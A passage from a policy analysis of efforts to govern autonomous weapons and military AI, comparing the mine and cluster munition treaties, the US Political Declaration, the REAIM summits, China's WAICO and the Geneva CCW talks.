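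A critic could answer that a gunner who shells a trench makes no decision about the individuals in it either, but the gunner does choose a place and a moment, knowing something about who is there. A drone that searches for an hour may attack somewhere its commander has never seen. This is a good reply, but its strength depends on how far and how long the weapon searches. A drone confined to one trench for one minute would be morally close to a shell. The ethical argument therefore supports strict limits on time and area more clearly than a total ban. The difficulty of recognising people is the better reason for a total ban, at least until someone shows that machines can do it reliably in battle.

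Most governments have banned one autonomous weapon that targets people, the anti-personnel mine. The history of that ban is unusually good evidence about how a wider ban might fare.

### What the mine and cluster munition treaties changed

In 1996 the CCW parties agreed to restrict landmines but not to ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 did so in Ottawa in December 1997. About 160 states are parties today. The United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and both Koreas have not joined.

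The cluster munition treaty followed in 2008. It bans bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives, some of which lie unexploded for years and kill people who find them. Wan and colleagues count 111 states that have signed up. The United States, China and Russia have not joined it either.

Both treaties seem to have influenced countries outside them. More than 50 countries once produced anti-personnel mines, and only about a dozen still do or reserve the right to. Open trade in the mines has almost ended. The mine treaty doesn't explain all of this change, because the United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, when the campaign against them was just beginning. The same public pressure helped produce both the American decision and the treaty.

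The effect on suppliers is clearer for cluster munitions. In 2016 Textron, the last American company making them, announced that it would stop, citing falling orders and a political climate that made foreign sales hard to get approved. No law required this, but the treaty had removed many possible customers and helped make the weapon embarrassing to sell.

The war in Ukraine showed the limits of this influence. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions openly. The United States began sending them to Ukraine in July 2023 despite public objections from Canada, Spain and other allies, and it approved anti-personnel mines for Ukraine in November 2024. Wan and colleagues write that the cluster munition treaty has imposed "real reputational costs" on users. That is plausible, since Washington hesitated for months and had to defend the decision to its allies, but it still sent the cluster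 munitions because it feared that Ukraine would run out of shells.

The two treaties therefore seem to have affected what non-members made, sold and used in peacetime and in smaller wars, but not what they did in a war they thought they might lose. China would see a war over Taiwan as one it might lose, and quite possibly the United States would too.

### The countries that left

In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty. All five border Russia, which is not a party and has laid mines across much of Ukraine. Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munition treaty. Ukraine cannot complete a withdrawal from the mine treaty while it is at war, so it announced that it was suspending its obligations, a step the treaty does not provide for.

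These governments had belonged to the treaties for years and had destroyed their stockpiles or, in Ukraine's case, part of them. They left because they had come to expect an attack by a neighbour that had never accepted the ban, not because the weapons had changed. They decided that it was no longer safe to follow the ban alone.

Some of them have the same doubts about autonomous weapons. Fifteen states abstained on the 2024 autonomous-weapons resolution (Human Rights Watch, 2024), including Ukraine and five countries that side with it against Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania). All six except Romania then left the mine treaty or tried to suspend it within about a year. Only Poland abstained again on the weaker 2025 resolution, so the pattern is limited evidence. But a government that wants mines to slow a Russian invasion will probably also want drones that keep attacking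 when Russian jammers cut their radio links.

The mine treaty has kept about 97% of its members despite the withdrawals, and the plenary voted for its implementation in December 2025 by 159 to one, with 19 abstentions. But most of those members do not have a hostile great power as a neighbour. Japan and the Philippines are in a position more like Finland's. If either joined a ban on autonomous weapons that China ignored, a crisis over Taiwan could put it under the same pressure to leave.

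### Would it matter without the United States and China?

Supporters of a stand-alone treaty argue mainly that, even if the major powers did not join at once, it would create a norm, discourage suppliers and make using the weapons more politically damaging. Wan and colleagues concede that the treaty would not immediately bind those powers, but argue that standards "have a way of spreading".

In the earlier example, building autonomous weapons scored 1 point more than holding back, whatever the rival did. A political stigma that lowered a builder's score by more than 1 point would therefore make restraint the better choice, even without inspectors.

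That assumes other countries can tell that the weapons are autonomous. Cluster munitions leave unexploded bomblets that anyone can photograph, but an autonomous drone may leave the same wreckage as a piloted one. Investigators needed access to the software to make the case about the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia. If outsiders could identify autonomous weapons only half the time, the penalty from stigma would have to exceed 2 points. The verification problem therefore weakens a norm as well as a formal US-China treaty.

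Stigma also depends on evidence of harm. Campaigners against mines could point to thousands of people who lost limbs every year. Few deaths can yet be confidently traced to autonomous weapons, and supporters of a treaty want to act before there are many. Acting early is sensible, but it leaves them without the kind of photographs and testimony that persuaded governments in the 1990s.

Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked at the Pentagon on the 2023 revision of its directive on autonomous weapons, doubts the whole approach. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (Hiebert, 2026) quotes his warning that negotiations risk becoming "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". Armies are adopting AI quickly while diplomats mostly discuss how to restrain it. A treaty written by governments that do not use the weapons might, for example,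 require constant radio contact, which no army at the front in Ukraine could maintain.

The risk is real, but negotiators could reduce it by consulting soldiers and engineers from countries at war, and by choosing simple bans over technical standards that soon go out of date. Horowitz's concern is a stronger objection to detailed rules on testing and control than to a ban on attacking people, which would not depend on the quality of radio links.

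Critics also say that such a treaty would bind only countries that pose little military threat. The list of sponsors supports this criticism. Austria's co-sponsors in 2025 included Ireland, Kiribati, Liechtenstein and San Marino, but not the United States, China, Russia, Israel, Turkey, Iran or Ukraine, which make or use armed drones in large numbers. The criticism is largely right about a war between the great powers.

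The argument is less convincing for smaller wars, where armies buy many of their drones abroad. If enough buyers joined a treaty, Turkish or Chinese manufacturers would lose part of the market for fully autonomous models, much as Textron lost customers for cluster munitions. They could still sell piloted versions of the same aircraft and offer the autonomous software separately, so members would need to ban the software too. The treaty could do little about general-purpose parts, such as the Nvidia computer in the Molniya, because they have many civilian uses.

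Hiebert thinks it is "magical thinking" to expect the great powers to give up a technology that serves their interests, but he wants middle powers to develop rules and preserve them until the great powers see the rules' value. That might take a disaster, such as an autonomous weapon killing hundreds of civilians by mistake. Governments would then look for an existing text to adopt, and a treaty already in force would be more useful than a draft.

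A treaty could also affect the United States through its allies, even if neither the United States nor China joined. The mine and cluster munition treaties forbid members to assist anyone in using the banned weapons, although the cluster munition treaty expressly allows military cooperation with non-members. The Philippines, which co-sponsored the 2025 resolution, gives American forces access to bases close to Taiwan. If the Philippines joined a treaty with a strict rule on assistance, it might have to refuse to host American autonomous drones. China has no comparable network of allied bases, so it would lose much less. American officials would then have grounds to say that the treaty, though its rules were the same for every member, restricted American forces more than Chinese ones.

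## Voluntary declarations outside the UN

A government that wants some rules for military AI but no treaty can endorse a voluntary declaration. The United States and China both endorsed one at a summit in The Hague in February 2023, but declined to endorse a similar one in Spain three years later.

### The American declaration of 2023

Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's senior arms-control official, presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Breaking Defense describes the declaration as a generalised version of the Pentagon's policy, offered to other countries.

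The final version, from November 2023, contains ten measures. Governments should review whether their military AI complies with international law, and senior officials should oversee the uses with the most serious consequences. Each system should have well-defined uses and undergo rigorous testing within them. Operators should learn its limits so that they do not trust its output too readily, and armed forces should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The text also places military AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control". The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* reprints the text with commentary.

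The declaration covers all military AI, including decision-support systems and the software that helps find a country's leaders, which the Geneva definition leaves out. But it prohibits nothing, so an army could plan a strike on a president with well-tested software and trained analysts, conclude that the strike was lawful, and still comply with all ten measures.

The February version also included an earlier promise by the United States, Britain and France to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Jenkins said that officials had removed it so that it "did not become a stumbling block" for other governments. Joe Wang, a former State Department official, told Breaking Defense that human control of nuclear weapons seemed like "the lowest-hanging fruit", so its removal shows how little a declaration can require if dozens of governments are to endorse it.

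The number of endorsers then grew quickly, to 47 states by late November (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*) and 54 by March 2024 (Akin Gump, 2024, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*). They included most of the main US allies, as well as Libya, but not China or Russia. Israel and Ukraine were missing from an early list of 31, and DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggests this was because both were already using AI in their wars.

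Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that China was absent because it wanted to counterbalance American efforts to set standards, and because it often objects to the word "responsible" as politically charged and lacking objective clarity. The first reason is more convincing, because China endorsed the Hague text, which also called for "responsible" military AI but came from the Netherlands and South Korea.

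In March 2024 the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, who planned three working groups to put the declaration into practice. The Trump administration does not appear to have renounced the declaration, but it has shown little sign of promoting it, and a government can abandon a declaration by ignoring it. Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, writes that the administration has "torpedoed" the dialogue on military AI led by Joe Biden's officials. She is describing American diplomacy in general, so this is only indirect evidence about the declaration. American forces may still follow many of the measures because the Pentagon's directive requires similar reviews and tests.

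### Three summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) as a forum for governments, companies and researchers. The first, in The Hague in February 2023, produced a "Call to Action" that urged governments to give priority to developing and using military AI responsibly. More than 50 countries endorsed it, including the United States and China, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research institute. Hiebert also records China's endorsement. A Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, does not count China as an endorser of the text from either of the first two summits, but it seems to have confused the two.

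Nearly 100 countries took part in the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, and more than 60 endorsed its "Blueprint for Action". According to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Blueprint sets out principles on compliance with international law, meaningful human control and accountability. The United States endorsed it and China did not. The hosts did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

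The Blueprint also restored the nuclear promise that Jenkins had removed. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes the Blueprint's call for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later, in Lima, Xi Jinping accepted a promise that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have objected to the Blueprint's wider wording or preferred to make the promise directly to Washington. The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

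The organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to 4 and 5 February 2026, when delegates from 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain. The outcome document, "Pathways to Action", has 20 principles. It affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourages clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. It also calls for governments to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security".

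Only 35 governments signed at the summit. More endorsed the document afterwards, and the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now has 45 names. The list omits the United States, China, Russia, Israel and India but includes Ukraine, Turkey and Pakistan, which have much at stake in military drones.

RSIS finds that governments adopted two of the five core recommendations from an independent commission that the first summit set up. These were on following law and ethics and on keeping humans responsible. Governments left out a permanent forum for dialogue, a network of experts, and a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS says nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on their arsenals. That explains why they avoided a treaty, but not why the new text also lacked the voluntary promise, which Britain had accepted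 as a co-host in Seoul.

Some governments apparently declined to endorse the declaration for reasons that had little to do with AI. Reuters' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that attendees blamed uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe, though it quotes no government directly on this. The list of endorsers fits that account. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland are missing, though all four had co-sponsored the General Assembly's resolution on military AI a few months earlier. They depend heavily on American protection against Russia, and may not have wanted to sign a text that Washington had just refused. However, Finland, which also borders Russia, did sign.

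### Why Washington declined in 2026

The Trump administration does not appear to have publicly explained its refusal. The document's content is unlikely to be the reason, since much of it resembles the Pentagon's own directive, and its national security clause let each government decide what to keep secret.

A more likely reason is that the administration had come to see such precautions as obstacles. In September 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". Hiebert notes that Hegseth called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI in a January 2026 memo, less than a month before the summit. Endorsing 20 principles on responsible use would have sent the Pentagon a conflicting message.

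A third explanation, drawn from Ruben Brekelmans's comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, is that governments fear helping less scrupulous rivals. According to Hayadan, Mark Tsagas, a law lecturer at the University of East London, argues that this fear stops governments from turning principles into rules. The argument is strong when applied to a treaty but weaker for a document that Washington could have signed and then interpreted for itself. The United States had endorsed the Seoul text even though China had not, so China's absence alone can't explain the change.

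Washington still pursues some voluntary commitments. It has since proposed a non-binding text in Geneva and, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, reached the Shenzhen understanding with Xi. The United States can block wording it dislikes in both settings. At a REAIM summit it can decline to endorse the document, but the other governments can still issue it.

### China's new AI organisation

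Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. Caixin Global (2026) describes WAICO as an intergovernmental body outside the UN system, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

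WAICO does not cover military AI. In a clause-by-clause review of its agreement, the international law professor Magliveras (2026) finds that Article 3 expressly confines it to the civilian domain. Its tasks include helping members develop AI, matching suppliers with customers, coordinating technical standards and encouraging open-source software. Its members would have to amend the agreement before it could limit autonomous weapons or software for locating leaders. This weakens Dodge and Hochberg's suspicion that WAICO is a way to slow the United States down, at least on weapons.

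WAICO's civilian limit applies to its own activities but doesn't cover how members later use what they learn. An engineer who learns to train image-recognition software for farming can use much the same methods to recognise vehicles from a drone. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, including Iran, Myanmar and Sudan, and notes that most have limited technical capabilities. WAICO could therefore help some armies indirectly, though it has no authority to discuss how they use AI.

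Its voting rule is unusual for a Chinese project on AI. Members try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two thirds of those present and voting can decide. A quorum would be 25 of the 37 members, and 17 of those could outvote China. China defends consensus in the Geneva talks on weapons, but it seems willing to risk losing a vote on training courses and technical standards among mostly friendly governments.

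The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said at a briefing in November that China was taking the lead in ratifying it (Mchunu, 2026: *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*).

### The tracks compared

In the table, "checks" means any way for one government to verify what another does. The positions on the two sets of General Assembly resolutions come from the plenary votes of December 2025.

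| Track | Membership | Voting rule | Scope | Legal force | Checks | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW talks in Geneva | 128 parties | Consensus | Autonomous weapons | Undecided; a protocol would bind states that accept it | None in the December 2025 draft | Wants a non-binding text | Supports a treaty in principle, with no date | Opposes new law |
| General Assembly, autonomous weapons | 193 states | Two thirds of votes cast | Autonomous weapons | Recommendations | None | Against | Abstained | Against |
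| General Assembly, military AI | 193 states | Two thirds of votes cast | Mainly other military AI | Recommendations | None | Against | Almost certainly for | Against |
| Political Declaration | 54 states by March 2024 | No vote; each state chooses | All military AI | None | None | Wrote it; no longer visibly promotes it | Not endorsed | Not endorsed |
| REAIM summits | 85 states attended in 2026 | No vote; each state chooses | All military AI | None | Voluntary exchange of information | Endorsed in 2023 and 2024, not 2026 | Endorsed in 2023 only | Endorsed none |
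| WAICO | 38 founding members, by China's count | Consensus, then two thirds | Civilian AI only | Binding founding agreement, once in force | None for military AI | Not a member | Founder; has ratified | Signed |
| US-China understandings | Two states | Both must agree | Nuclear decisions, AI incidents and, by the American account, major military decisions | None | None | Takes part | Takes part | Not a party |

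Only the CCW talks include all three powers and could produce a binding rule on weapons, but any of the three can block it. The tracks that cover software for finding leaders are all non-binding. No track gives one government a right to inspect another's weapons, so even if the United States and China joined every track, each would still rely on its own intelligence to learn whether the other complied.

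A ministry with one or two specialists can't prepare properly for every forum on military AI. In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) call the June 2026 exchanges in Geneva a new forum. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that only 31 member states sent Guterres their views on military AI for his 2025 report, compared with 73 on autonomous weapons a year earlier. They infer that governments have better-developed positions on autonomous weapons. Guterres's report also records a concern that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the debate and undermine more inclusive efforts.

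### Do voluntary norms delay law?

Campaigners have good reason to suspect that voluntary declarations compete with a treaty. Breaking Defense reports that Washington's approach in 2023 was partly an attempt to "fend off" calls for a ban. Wang saw an advantage in a declaration that "gives us some wiggle room", but campaigners want a treaty to remove that room. In Geneva, voluntary texts competed directly with law, as Washington has twice proposed non-binding texts while other governments were asking for a protocol.

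There is less sign of delay outside Geneva, because governments that endorse declarations often keep asking for more. Austria, which leads the campaign for a treaty, agreed to help chair the Political Declaration's working groups. Of the 42 countries that were ready in September 2025 to negotiate an instrument in Geneva, 22 later endorsed the document from A Coruña. They had not specified that the instrument must be binding, but they clearly did not think a declaration was enough. Russia has obstructed the talks without endorsing any of these declarations. Russian and American vetoes would probably have stopped a protocol even if the declarations had not existed.

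### Do they prepare the ground for it?

REAIM has helped bring military AI to the UN. Its two founders also sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on the subject, and 66 other states co-sponsored the 2025 resolution. RSIS regards the resolutions as a way to bring the summits' ideas to more governments, not as a rival process. But so far the ideas have only moved from one non-binding forum to another, and the commission's one proposal for a treaty was dropped at the third summit.

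Declarations do not appear to be leading steadily towards law, because later ones have not asked for more while keeping their supporters. REAIM's texts became more detailed, but the number of endorsers fell from more than 60 to 45. The nuclear promise disappeared from the American declaration in 2023, returned in Seoul and was absent again in Spain. The American declaration lost its main promoter after one election. RSIS doubts that a fourth summit should produce another document and would prefer it to concentrate on practical safeguards.

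Voluntary rules can become law quickly after a disaster. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published guidelines on telling other countries about radioactive releases that might cross a border. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had used the guidelines to write a binding convention, which the United States, the Soviet Union and China signed. A serious accident with an autonomous weapon might likewise lead governments to make existing voluntary rules binding, such as those on testing or on switching off a faulty system.

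The convention, however, required governments to report accidents, not to give up reactors or weapons, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons was optional. It is therefore a better precedent for a US-China agreement on reporting AI accidents than for one that limits autonomous weapons. The two governments agreed in September to establish a communication channel for AI incidents, which gives them a starting point.
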